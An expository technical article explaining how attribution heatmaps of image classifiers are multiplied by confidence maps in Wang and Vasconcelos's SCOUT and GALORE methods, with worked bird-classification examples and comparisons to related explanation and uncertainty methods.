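# Weighting attribution maps by classifier confidence

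## What attribution maps and confidence scores are

An attribution map is a heatmap that shows how much each place in an image contributed to one output of a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. Researchers use these maps to check what a classifier relies on, and developers can show them to a doctor or a biologist to justify a prediction. Some methods multiply the map by a measure of the classifier's confidence, to keep bright only the places that both support the prediction and raise the classifier's confidence in it.

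Pei Wang and Nuno Vasconcelos of the University of California, San Diego, introduced confidence weighting in *SCOUT* (2020) to sharpen maps of very similar classes. In *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions* (2023), they extended it into a framework named GALORE and claimed that the weighted maps are more specific to the predicted class and more convincing than plain ones. Judging that claim requires knowing how a classifier arrives at a class and at a number for its confidence.

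### From pixels to probabilities

Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters over the output of the layer before it. The last of these layers produces a coarse grid, which has 14 × 14 positions in VGG-16, a network common in explanation research. Each position holds one number, called an activation, for each filter, and all the activations of one filter form a channel. A high activation means that the filter's pattern, perhaps a beak or a patch of red feathers, is strongly present at that position. The grid keeps the rough layout of the photograph, so software can stretch a map computed on the grid over the image.

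The remaining layers turn the grid into one raw score per class, the logit. A last step, the softmax, converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{z_i}}$$

The probabilities are positive and add up to one, and the class with the largest probability is the prediction. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that a feature that raises all logits equally has no effect on any probability, yet can show up strongly in a heatmap computed from a single logit.

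### Gradient times activation and its relatives

An attribution function computes an attribution map. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) defines the function's task as determining the contribution of each input feature to one chosen output. The contributions form the map when they are arranged in the shape of the input.

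The simplest function that works on the grid is gradient times activation. Write $F_{ijk}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $g$ for the output to explain. The value of the map at position $(i,j)$ is

$$a_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial g}{\partial F_{ijk}}\, F_{ijk}$$

The activation measures how much of the feature is there, and the derivative measures how fast the output would rise if that activation rose a little. Suppose a position has two channels with activations 3 and 1 and derivatives 0.5 and −0.2. Multiplying each activation by its derivative and adding the results gives the position a value of 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) interprets the same product, taken at the input, as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero.

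The estimate is exact for networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, so that each logit is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Draelos and Carin (2020) consider these networks in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, where they call gradient times activation HiResCAM. Its values at all positions add up to exactly the logit minus the constant. This is not guaranteed when there are more layers between the last convolutional layer and the output. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, also justifies the method using game theory. If one treats the grid positions as players who share credit for the output, and approximates the network as linear around the image, the value at each position is that player's Shapley value, a standard measure of a fair share.

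Grad-CAM is the best-known relative. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first average the derivatives of a class's logit over the whole grid, which leaves one weight $w_k$ per channel. The map is the weighted sum of the channels with all negative values set to zero:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k F_{ijk}\Big)$$

Grad-CAM drops the negative values because those places probably belong to other categories in the image. It also averages the derivatives over each channel, so a channel gets the same weight everywhere, even if it counts for a class in one corner and against it in another. The map can therefore highlight places that the network did not use. In networks that average each channel over the grid before a single final layer, such as ResNets and DenseNets, the derivatives within a channel are equal at the layer just before that averaging. At that layer,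 the two functions give the same map, up to a constant factor and the treatment of negative values.

Integrated gradients addresses a different weakness, which is that a plain gradient assigns no attribution to an input where the function is flat, even if that input raised the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the derivative is zero, although the output has risen to 1. Integrated gradients instead averages the derivatives along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image, and multiplies that average by the difference between image and baseline. The attributions add up to the difference in output between the two. In GALORE, Wang and Vasconcelos apply this method to activations instead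 of pixels, with 50 steps.

Raw values from these functions have no common scale, so GALORE applies min-max normalisation to every map. It subtracts the map's smallest value from all entries, then divides them by the largest value that remains. The dimmest place becomes 0 and the brightest 1, however strong or weak the evidence was. Brightness in a normalised map can therefore be used to rank places within one image but not to compare images.

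The choice of function can matter a good deal. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A prediction therefore has no single attribution map, because the map depends on the function and output chosen.

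### The trouble with similar classes

The leading example in both works by Wang and Vasconcelos is a photograph of a cardinal, a red songbird. In the 2023 version, the network predicts "Cardinal" with a confidence of 0.76. The attribution map of the predicted class (the class map, or plain map when used alone) highlights the whole bird. The main alternative is the Summer Tanager, another red bird, which differs from the cardinal mostly in the head. The map doesn't show this difference, though it would be enough to tell a bird from a dog.

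Wang and Vasconcelos report this as a general pattern on CUB200, a dataset of 200 bird classes in which most photographs show a single bird. On these photographs, Grad-CAM maps cover most of the bird and change little from one leading class to the next. Wang and Vasconcelos had already noted in 2020 that heatmaps work better when the object sits in a large background than when it fills the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues had earlier called their Grad-CAM maps class-discriminative because, in a picture with a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" highlighted the cat but not the dog. The two findings are compatible because separating two animals in a picture is easier than separating two possible classes for the same animal.

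An invented example shows how the overlap arises. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, Cardinal and Summer Tanager, and an image has only two regions, a red body and a head. The body adds 4 to both logits, and the head adds 1.15 only to the Cardinal logit. The logits are then 5.15 for Cardinal and 4 for Summer Tanager, and the softmax gives Cardinal a probability of 0.76. Only the head distinguishes the two classes, yet the body is more than three times as bright as the head in the map of the Cardinal logit, and it is also bright in the map of the Summer Tanager logit.

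One way out is to explain the probability and not the logit. Using the derivative of the softmax that Lerma and Lucas work out, the gradient of the Cardinal probability in this two-class case is

$$\nabla p_{\text{card}} = p_{\text{card}}\,(1 - p_{\text{card}})\,\big(\nabla z_{\text{card}} - \nabla z_{\text{tan}}\big)$$

Subtracting the evidence for the rival class removes the body from the map. The drawback is that the probability's gradient is also multiplied by a factor that falls from 0.18 at a probability of 0.76 to 0.001 at 0.999, so the gradient is almost zero when the classifier is nearly certain. For this reason Lerma and Lucas, who otherwise prefer probabilities, suggest logits for Grad-CAM. GALORE's formulas use the class probability. A map of the probability already includes some comparison with the rival classes, so how much confidence weighting can add depends on whether the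 plain map is computed from the probability or the logit.

More recently, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, measured how much the maps for a network's top two classes overlap. For each of a set of correctly classified images, they compared the brightest 5% of pixels in the two maps. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below one half, which is a lenient bar. On ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 everyday categories, Grad-CAM failed with three of four networks (ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt-Large) and passed with DenseNet-201. It failed with DenseNet-201 too when they computed the map at a different late layer. The problem is therefore not confined to birds, but it depends partly on the network and on the layer used to compute the map.

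### Confidence, and two ways to multiply by it

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 for how sure the classifier is of its prediction on a given image. The simplest is the largest softmax probability. Other scores depend on how widely the probabilities are spread over the classes, or come from a second network that learns to predict which images are difficult. A high score does not guarantee a correct prediction. Because a network computes the score from activations, as it does a logit, an attribution function can produce a map of it. This confidence map shows which places in the image raise the score.

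"Multiplying by confidence" can mean two different operations. The first multiplies the whole class map by the score, so a score of 0.76 makes every place 24% dimmer. This can help in a display of many images, where it fades the maps of doubtful predictions. However, it doesn't change the ranking of places within an image, and a later min-max normalisation undoes it.

The second operation multiplies the class map by the confidence map at each location, which can change how the locations rank. Suppose the class map has 0.9 on the cardinal's body and 0.6 on its head, while the confidence map has 0.2 on the body and 0.9 on the head. The products are 0.18 and 0.54, so the head is now brighter than the body. Wang and Vasconcelos propose this operation and call the result a self-aware attributive explanation; "product map" is a plainer name. Whether real confidence maps favour the head in this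 way is an empirical question.

### Class-specific, faithful, convincing

Wang and Vasconcelos describe the product map as "sharper and more convincing" and as emphasising more class-specific regions. A map can have any one of these qualities without the others, and none of them means that the map accurately shows what the classifier relied on.

A map is class-specific if it highlights what distinguishes the predicted class from others rather than the whole object. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two questions a user might have, "Why Husky?" and "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?". Fur and four legs are a reasonable answer to the first question but don't help with the second, because both breeds have them. One way to test whether a map is class-specific is to use annotations of object parts to check whether the bright region falls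 on a part that differs between the classes.

A map is faithful if it highlights what the classifier uses, even when that isn't sensible. Draelos and Carin give the example of a network that recognises trains by the tracks, so a faithful map has to highlight the tracks. The usual test is to hide or reveal the highlighted pixels and see how the output changes.

Faithfulness in this sense can conflict with class-specificity. Williamson and colleagues designed their method, CASE, to remove the evidence that a class shares with the classes the network most often confuses it with. On VGG-19, CASE passed their overlap test, while two variants of Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Score-CAM, failed. But when they hid the brightest 5% of pixels, the probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 0.132 for CASE, against 0.154 for LayerCAM and 0.147 for Score-CAM. The gaps are small but statistically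 significant, and they make sense because hiding red feathers lowers the probability of "Cardinal" even if tanagers also have red feathers.

Whether a map is convincing depends on the people who look at it. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps, one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM, for a network in which HiResCAM provably matches the places the network used and Grad-CAM does not. For most categories, the workers more often judged the less faithful Grad-CAM map to be the one focused on the named object. They chose Grad-CAM over HiResCAM by 80% to 13% for sofas and 53% to 26% for dogs, but favoured HiResCAM for buses and potted plants. Focus on the object is only part of what makes an explanation persuasive, and the workers did not have to rely on the maps for any decision.

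## How a class map is multiplied by a confidence map

A product map combines two attribution maps of the same photograph. The class map explains the predicted class, and the confidence map explains the confidence score. Wang and Vasconcelos compute both with the same attribution function, and in their experiments they do so at the last convolutional layer.

### From photograph to product map

The classifier outputs a softmax probability $h_y(x)$ for the image $x$ and every class $y$. The predicted class $y^*$ is the one with the largest probability. The confidence score $s(x)$ comes either from these probabilities or from a second network that processes the image separately.

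Next, the attribution function computes the class map from the probability of the predicted class. With gradient times activation, this takes one backpropagation step, which calculates an output's derivatives one layer at a time, working backwards from the output.

The confidence map is computed in the same way as the class map, but starting from the confidence score $s(x)$ instead of $h_{y^*}(x)$. If the score depends only on the classifier's own probabilities, both maps use the same activations and differ only in the derivatives. If a separate network produces the score, the confidence map uses that network's activations and reflects the features it learned, which may differ from those behind the classifier's prediction.

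Min-max normalisation then rescales both maps to the range from 0 to 1, which removes negative values. This matters more for a product than for a single map, because two negative attributions multiply to a positive one. For example, a patch of background that counts against the predicted class and also lowers the confidence has a negative raw value in both maps. Without normalisation, the product would be positive, and the patch would appear to support the prediction.

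The last operation is the multiplication itself:

$$A(x, y^*) = a(h_{y^*}(x)) \cdot a(s(x))$$

Here $a$ is the attribution function, including the normalisation, so $a(h_{y^*}(x))$ is the class map and $a(s(x))$ is the confidence map. The dot denotes multiplication of their values at each grid position, which gives the product map $A(x, y^*)$. To get a clearly outlined region, Wang and Vasconcelos keep only the positions where the heatmap exceeds a threshold $T$.

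Suppose the raw class map for "Cardinal" has 0.14 on the bird's head, 0.20 on its body, 0.02 on the branch and −0.04 on the sky. Subtracting the smallest value gives 0.18, 0.24, 0.06 and 0, and dividing by the largest result gives 0.75, 1, 0.25 and 0. If the normalised confidence map is 1 on the head, 0.2 on the body, 0.4 on the branch and 0 on the sky, multiplying the two maps region by region gives 0.75, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. A threshold of 0.5 selects the head and the body in the normalised class map, but only the head in the product map.

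The highest value in the product map is 0.75 rather than 1 because the two maps peak in different places. This maximum varies from image to image, so a fixed threshold can select a large region in one photograph and nothing in another. Choosing the threshold so that every region covers the same share of the image makes comparisons between methods fairer. Wang and Vasconcelos do this when they compare their counterfactual explanations with those of other methods.

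### Why multiply?

Wang and Vasconcelos multiply the maps partly because a product is large only where all its factors are large. They describe the product as a measure of agreement that "drastically penalizes disagreements". An average penalizes them less. A location with 0.9 in one map and 0.1 in the other has the same average as a location with 0.5 in both, but its product is 0.09 instead of 0.25.

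Because the maps are multiplied, a low value in either one darkens that location in the product map. If the confidence map is close to zero on the cardinal's body, the body disappears from the product map, even if the classifier relied on it heavily to choose "Cardinal". The product map can therefore show what produced the prediction less faithfully than the class map does.

Their other reason is an analogy with probability. When two events are independent, the probability that both occur is the product of their probabilities. In the example, 0.75 would be the probability that the head matters for the class, 1 would be the probability that it matters for the confidence, and their product would be the probability that it matters for both. Wang and Vasconcelos admit that this is not exact, because the attributions of the class and of the confidence are not independent, but they defend the product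 as an approximation that takes little computation.

The dependence is easy to see when the confidence score is computed from the classifier's own probabilities, since a feature that raises the probability of the leading class will often raise the confidence too. In the extreme case, the confidence score is the probability of the predicted class, and the product map is the class map squared. When events are dependent, multiplying their probabilities can give the wrong joint probability. If two events each have a probability of 0.5 and always occur together, the probability of both is 0.5, but the product is 0.25. The normalised values aren't probabilities either, because the brightest place in every map gets a 1. The analogy with probability therefore doesn't explain what a value such as 0.75 means. It may motivate the multiplication, but the argument from agreement doesn't depend on it.

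Developers can build a network so that a product of this kind is an exact probability. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) does this by adding a hidden variable for the location of the cue that indicates the class. One branch of the network outputs a probability for each location, and another outputs the probability of each class given the location. By the definition of conditional probability, multiplying the two gives the joint probability of class and location, without requiring independence. The values in a class's map add up to the probability that the network assigns to the class. However, developers have to train the network in this form, and Kim and colleagues report that it classifies less accurately. A product map can explain an existing classifier, as long as the confidence score doesn't need its own network.

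Wang and Vasconcelos claim that the product map is sharper, more class-specific and more convincing than the plain map. As support, they report that its bright regions usually cover the attributes that distinguish the predicted class. The claim about sharpness follows partly from arithmetic, because the product of two numbers between 0 and 1 is never larger than either. At the same threshold, the region in the product map therefore always lies inside the region in the class map.

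A smaller region is more class-specific only if the confidence map is low on the features that the predicted class shares with competing classes. The formula doesn't guarantee this, but there is some reason to expect it, because a feature such as a red body also raises the score of the Summer Tanager and so does little to distinguish the two birds.

### One formula for several explanations

The product map is one case of a general formula in GALORE, which can also bring in the maps of other classes. Let $C$ be a set of such classes. The value of the heatmap at position $(i,j)$ is

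$$M_{ij} = m_\alpha\big(a_{ij}(h_{y^*}(x))\big) \cdot \prod_{c \in C} m_\beta\big(a_{ij}(h_c(x))\big) \cdot m_\gamma\big(a_{ij}(s(x))\big)$$

The symbol $\prod$ denotes the product of one factor for each class in $C$. The functions $m_\alpha$, $m_\beta$ and $m_\gamma$ can each leave an attribution map unchanged or replace it with the constant 1, which removes it from the formula. The function $m_\beta$ can also invert a map. Wang and Vasconcelos obtain four kinds of heatmap from these choices.

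| Heatmap | Factor for the predicted class | Factor for other classes | Factor for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain map | class map | none | none |
| Product map | class map | none | confidence map |
| Discriminant map | class map | inverted map of a rival class | confidence map |
| Deliberative map | none | maps of two candidate classes | map of $1 - s$ |

The discriminant map answers the question of why the image shows the predicted class and not a particular rival $y^c$, which the user chooses. Its formula is

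$$D(x, y^*, y^c) = a(h_{y^*}(x)) \cdot \bar{a}(h_{y^c}(x)) \cdot a(s(x))$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the complement of a map, that is, the map's largest value minus the value at each position. For a normalised map this is one minus the value, so a place that strongly supports the rival gets a factor near 0. The complement alone would also highlight the sky and other background, because they give no support to the rival. The class map keeps them dark.

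Wang and Vasconcelos use two discriminant maps to make a counterfactual explanation, which shows what would have to be different for the image to belong to the rival class. They compute one map on the original image and another on a random image of the rival class, with the roles of the two classes reversed. They choose the thresholds so that the highlighted regions have the same size. In one example, the regions cover the throat and bill, which are white and yellow in the Laysan Albatross but both black in the Sooty Albatross. When there are several rival classes, the formula includes the complement of each rival's map as a factor.

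The deliberative map has the opposite purpose, which is to find the places that make the classifier unsure. For two candidate classes $a$ and $b$, it is

$$I(x, \{a,b\}) = a(h_a(x)) \cdot a(h_b(x)) \cdot a(1 - s(x))$$

Here the last factor is an attribution map for the lack of confidence, so the product is bright only where a location supports both classes and makes the image difficult to classify. In their experiments, Wang and Vasconcelos take the five most probable classes for an image and compute a map for each of the ten pairs. They threshold each map to get a region, and call the region together with its pair of classes an "insecurity". They rank the insecurities by the average brightness of the map within each region.

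The predicted class doesn't have to be one of the pair. For a photograph of a Glaucous Gull, one insecurity covers the legs and belly, and its pair is the California Gull and the Herring Gull, which also have buff legs and a white belly. A biologist could use a list of insecurities to see which alternatives to reconsider and which parts of the image to check.

With gradient times activation or integrated gradients, the map of $1 - s$ can be computed from the confidence map without another attribution step. The derivatives of $1 - s$ are those of $s$ with the sign reversed, so the raw map also changes sign. After min-max normalisation, it equals one minus the confidence map. Grad-CAM, however, sets negative values to zero before normalisation. Its map of $s$ therefore loses the values at places that lower the confidence, and inverting the map cannot recover them.

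Continuing the invented example with a map for "Summer Tanager" shows how the three products pick out different places:

| Region | Cardinal map | Tanager map | Confidence map | Product map | Discriminant map | Deliberative map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Body | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Branch | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
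| Sky | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The discriminant map removes the body because the body is the strongest evidence for the tanager. The product map contains no information specific to the tanager, and dims the body only because the confidence map is low there. If the confidence map had been 0.9 on the body, the body would have stayed brighter than the head in the product map, but the discriminant map would still have removed it. The discriminant map is therefore more direct for a user who already has a rival class in mind. The product map is useful when the user has no particular rival in mind, or when there are too many to name.

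*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has the same goal as the discriminant map but doesn't use a confidence map. It subtracts a fraction of the rival class's logit, by default 0.6, from the predicted class's logit and computes an attribution map of the difference. Features that support both classes largely cancel out before any heatmap is computed, whereas GALORE computes a map for each class and then multiplies.

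### From SCOUT to GALORE

Wang and Vasconcelos first multiplied class maps by a map of difficulty rather than confidence, in *Deliberative Explanations* (2019), which introduced the search for insecurities. They wrote the combination as an unspecified function of two class maps and the difficulty map, used the product, and left other functions to future work. GALORE keeps the product but chooses the candidate classes differently. It takes the most probable classes for the whole image, while the 2019 method looked for the classes with the largest attributions at each location.

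A year later, in SCOUT, Wang and Vasconcelos turned the difficulty score into a confidence score to solve a problem with discriminant maps. They begin with an ideal case in which someone has marked exactly which places belong to the predicted class and which to the rival. Two maps are then enough to find the places that matter, which are those marked for the predicted class but not for the rival. In practice, attribution maps have to replace the marks. They may be good enough for two very different classes, but the maps of a cardinal and a tanager are too coarse to isolate the small part that differs.

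Wang and Vasconcelos therefore chose the confidence map to sharpen the maps. They describe it as "usually much sharper" than the two class maps and illustrate this with the cardinal photograph. A discriminant region in SCOUT thus must have strong attribution to the predicted class, weak attribution to the rival, and high confidence.

They treat confidence as a property of each region, although the score is a single number for the whole image. They write that regions which clearly belong to the predicted class give a score close to 1, and regions which clearly do not give a score close to 0. But the confidence map divides up the contributions to the whole-image score. It does not measure how sure the classifier would be if it saw only one region. For example, a bird's head and wing might each be enough to identify it. When the head is visible, the wing adds little to the confidence, so it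 could be dim in the confidence map even though the classifier would recognise the bird from the wing alone.

SCOUT lists the use of confidence to improve attributive explanations among its contributions. But its experiments compare the plain class map with the full discriminant map, which includes both the confidence map and the complement of the rival class's map. Any improvement could come from either addition. Wang and Vasconcelos made the product of only the class map and the confidence map a separate explanation in GALORE in 2023.

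Mathematically, the change only removes the rival from the discriminant map, but it also changes what the confidence map has to do. In a discriminant map, the rival's complement already suppresses shared features, and the confidence map sharpens the result. A product map has no rival term, so the confidence map has to suppress those features by itself. GALORE tests the product map with different confidence scores, but Wang and Vasconcelos compare attribution functions and network architectures only for deliberative and counterfactual explanations, reasoning that attributive explanations involve no new algorithm.

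### What the second map costs

A plain map computed with gradient times activation needs one forward pass to make the prediction and one backpropagation step to explain it. If the confidence score comes from the classifier's own probabilities, the product map adds one more backpropagation step and one multiplication per grid position, or 196 multiplications on a 14 × 14 grid. The extra step is short because it stops at the last convolutional layer.

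Other choices add more computation. Integrated gradients with 50 steps needs 50 gradient calculations for each map, so a product map takes about 100. A separate confidence network must also process the image, and developers must first train it together with the classifier, so they can't add such a score to a finished classifier without further training.

Wang and Vasconcelos report that SCOUT, with the softmax probability as the score, produced counterfactual explanations for 26.5 images per second with VGG-16 and 78.5 with ResNet-50 on a single NVIDIA Titan Xp GPU. An earlier method by Goyal and colleagues, which searches exhaustively for matching features in two images, processed 0.02 and 1.13 images per second, respectively. A product map should be faster to compute than a SCOUT explanation on the same hardware, because it combines only two attribution maps, while a counterfactual explanation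 combines six, three for each of its two images.

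## Which confidence score to use

The product map can be computed with any confidence score, but a useful score should be low on images that the classifier gets wrong, and its attribution map should pick out the features that separate the predicted class from similar ones. Research on confidence has mostly tested the first property, by ranking whole images. A score can do well on such tests and still produce a confidence map that adds nothing to the class map.

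### Scores computed from the class probabilities

Wang and Vasconcelos compare three scores in GALORE. Two are self-referential, meaning that they use only the classifier's own outputs. The simpler one is the largest softmax probability:

$$s_{\text{soft}}(x) = \max_y h_y(x)$$

The certainty score also depends on how the rest of the probability is spread over the other classes. It uses the entropy, a standard measure of spread, and divides it by $\log C$, the largest entropy possible with $C$ classes:

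$$s_{\text{cert}}(x) = 1 + \frac{1}{\log C}\sum_y h_y(x)\log h_y(x)$$

The score is 1 when one class has all the probability and 0 when all classes are equally probable. Suppose a classifier with four classes gives 0.76 to Cardinal, 0.20 to Summer Tanager, 0.03 to Pine Grosbeak and 0.01 to Purple Finch. The entropy is 0.68 and its maximum is 1.39, so the certainty score is 1 − 0.68/1.39, or 0.51. Two other sets of probabilities show where the scores disagree:

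| Probabilities of the four classes | Largest softmax probability | Certainty score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76, 0.20, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 0.76, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The largest probability is the same in the first two rows, although only the first row has another class with a substantial probability. The certainty score differs between these rows, but it is higher for the last row, where two classes are about equally probable, than for the second, where Cardinal is more than nine times as probable as any other class.

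This oddity grows with the number of classes. With 200 classes, a tie between two birds has a certainty score of 0.87, because the classifier has ruled out the other 198. A red body that narrows the choice to cardinal and tanager accounts for most of the certainty, and the head that distinguishes them adds only the last 0.13. An attribution function that distributes the whole rise in the score across the image, as integrated gradients does, could make the body bright in the confidence map, which is the opposite of what a class-specific map needs.

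The largest softmax probability has a simpler problem, since in GALORE multiplying by its confidence map only squares the class map.

### A second network that predicts difficulty

The third candidate, the easiness score, comes from earlier work on classifiers that decline to label images they would probably get wrong. In *Towards Realistic Predictors*, Wang and Vasconcelos (2018) argued that a classifier is poor at identifying the images that are hard for it, because it makes mistakes on them. They added a second network that receives the same image and outputs a difficulty between 0 and 1. The easiness score is one minus this difficulty.

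Nobody has to label images as hard or easy, because the classifier's results on the training images provide the target. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class of training image $i$, and $d_i$ the predicted difficulty. The difficulty network minimises

$$L_{\text{difficulty}} = -\sum_i \big[p_i \log(1-d_i) + (1-p_i)\log d_i\big]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $d_i$ to zero gives $d_i = 1 - p_i$. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.2, the loss pushes the difficulty towards 0.8. The classifier in turn minimises

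$$L_{\text{classifier}} = -\sum_i d_i \log p_i$$

This is the usual cross-entropy loss with the difficulty as a weight, so hard images count for more. Wang and Vasconcelos had trouble getting the training to converge when they minimised both losses at once, so they alternate, freezing one network while they update the other. As the classifier improves on an image, the image's difficulty and weight fall, and training shifts to the images that are still hard.

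On a new image, the easiness score is thus a prediction of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, whichever class that is. No formula can compute it from the class probabilities alone. For example, if the classifier confidently mistook a certain kind of tanager for a cardinal during training, the largest softmax probability is high on images of that tanager, but the easiness score should be low. The weakness is that the second network can only learn from failures that occur in training, and there are few of these if the classifier fits its training images almost perfectly.

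Wang and Vasconcelos compared the difficulty network's score with the largest softmax probability by using each to reject hard images and measuring accuracy on the rest. On MIT67, a dataset of 67 kinds of indoor scene, they first set thresholds that rejected 5% of the training images. The same VGG-16 classifier reached 75.0% accuracy on the accepted test images with the difficulty network and 72.9% with the softmax probability. With thresholds that rejected 25%, the softmax probability did slightly better, at 83.0% against 82.6%. ImageNet showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. Because the thresholds came from the training images, the two scores may have rejected different numbers of test images, so the small differences are weak evidence for either score.

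Wang and Vasconcelos also found that the two networks should have the same architecture but separate weights. When the networks shared their convolutional layers, the classifier's accuracy on MIT67 fell from 72.3% to 67.6%. This shows that training one set of layers for both tasks harms the classifier. Wang and Vasconcelos also take it as strong evidence against self-referential scores, but it doesn't show that a score computed from a finished classifier is unreliable. GALORE nevertheless uses the easiness score for most of its experiments, after it did best in most comparisons on annotated object parts.

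### Belief and missing evidence

Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so they do not reveal how much evidence there was in total. Evidential deep learning changes the network's output to include this. For each of $K$ classes the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. With $S = \sum_k (e_k + 1)$, the belief mass of class $k$, the uncertainty mass and the expected class probability are

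$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad p_k = \frac{e_k+1}{S}$$

The belief masses and the uncertainty mass add up to one. Suppose one image yields evidence of 8.5 for Cardinal and none for three other birds, while a second image yields 75 for Cardinal and 7 for each of the others. Both images give a probability of 0.76 for Cardinal and 0.08 for each of the others. But the first image has an uncertainty mass of 0.32 and a belief mass of 0.68 for Cardinal, while the second has an uncertainty mass of 0.04 and a belief mass of 0.75 for Cardinal.

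Either $1-u$ or the largest belief mass could serve as a confidence score. The largest belief mass suits a product map better, because $1-u$ is also high when there is plenty of evidence for two classes at once.

Developers have to train the network for this purpose. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) describes the standard loss, which has two parts. The first is the expected squared distance between the correct label and class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. The second penalises evidence for wrong classes.

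The uncertainty mass depends heavily on how $W$, the weight of the assumptions made before seeing the image, is set. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the uncertainty mass as $W/S$, where $S$ is the total evidence plus $W$. Researchers usually set $W$ to the number of classes, $K$, but some set it to 2. For a classifier with 200 classes and 200 units of evidence, the uncertainty mass is 0.5 under the first choice and about 0.01 under the second.

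The meaning of the uncertainty mass is also in dispute. Liu and colleagues interpret it as uncertainty about an image's class probabilities, not about what the network has failed to learn. Critics likewise found that it doesn't properly measure what the network has failed to learn, since it doesn't shrink to zero even with unlimited training data. Yoon and Kim trained an evidential network on a mixture of clean and ambiguous handwritten digits, then tested it on pictures of clothing. The uncertainty for the clothing should have been clearly higher, but it overlapped substantially with that for the ambiguous digits. A high uncertainty mass can therefore mean that an image is ambiguous, not that evidence is missing.

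### Maps of missing and conflicting evidence

Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, turn belief masses into two heatmaps, one for missing evidence (which they call vacuity) and one for conflicting evidence (dissonance). They first compute an attribution map for every class, mainly with FullGrad, an attribution function that also includes the contributions of the constant terms inside the network. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the normalised map of class $k$ at position $(i,j)$. The map of missing evidence is

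$$V_{ij} = 1 - \sum_k b_k A^k_{ij}$$

For conflicting evidence, they take every pair of classes with belief masses above 0.1. At each position they multiply the similarity of the two map values by their average and by the average belief in the two classes. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the first two factors multiply to the smaller of the two map values. For a single pair of classes $k$ and $l$, the formula therefore reduces to

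$$D_{ij} = \frac{b_k + b_l}{2}\,\min\big(A^k_{ij}, A^l_{ij}\big)$$

With more than one pair, they average the results. Like GALORE's deliberative map, this map is bright where both classes have strong attributions, but it uses a minimum instead of a product.

An invented photograph of a red bird shows how differently the two maps behave. Suppose the belief masses are 0.5 for Cardinal and 0.4 for Summer Tanager:

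| Region | Cardinal map | Tanager map | Missing evidence | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Body | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Sky | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Missing evidence is highest in the sky, which has nothing to do with either bird. Inverting the missing-evidence map to get a confidence map would favour the body over the head, because both classes have strong attributions on the body. Inverting the map of conflicting evidence favours the head, as desired. Multiplying it by the Cardinal map gives 0.65 for the head and 0.55 for the body. Jeong and colleagues do not use their maps to weight a class map, so this use is untested.

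In one example from Jeong and colleagues, a photograph of a cat, the network had a belief of 0.35 in "cat" and 0.37 in "dog", and the conflict map highlighted the face and upper body, where the two animals look alike. Another picture showed the Statue of Liberty and a parachutist. The network had no class for statues and split its belief between "parachute" (0.47) and "church" (0.33), which left an uncertainty mass of only 0.21 although the main object was unfamiliar. They report that the conflict map marks both objects, but the formula is positive only where the two class maps overlap, so it is poorly suited to a conflict between objects in different places.

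To test the maps, Jeong and colleagues removed pixels from brightest to darkest and from darkest to brightest, and compared how much the network's outputs changed. The five datasets contained digits, house numbers, everyday objects (two sets) and brain scans. With FullGrad, removing the brightest pixels first lowered belief by 0.44 more on average than removing the darkest first. For conflict maps, it lowered conflict by 0.14 more. For maps of missing evidence, uncertainty rose by 0.17 more when the darkest pixels went first, as they had predicted. That result adds little to the first, because the darkest areas in a map of missing evidence are where belief is strongest. The evidence on conflict is also limited for digits and brain scans, since only 5 digit images and 33 brain scans had any conflict to remove.

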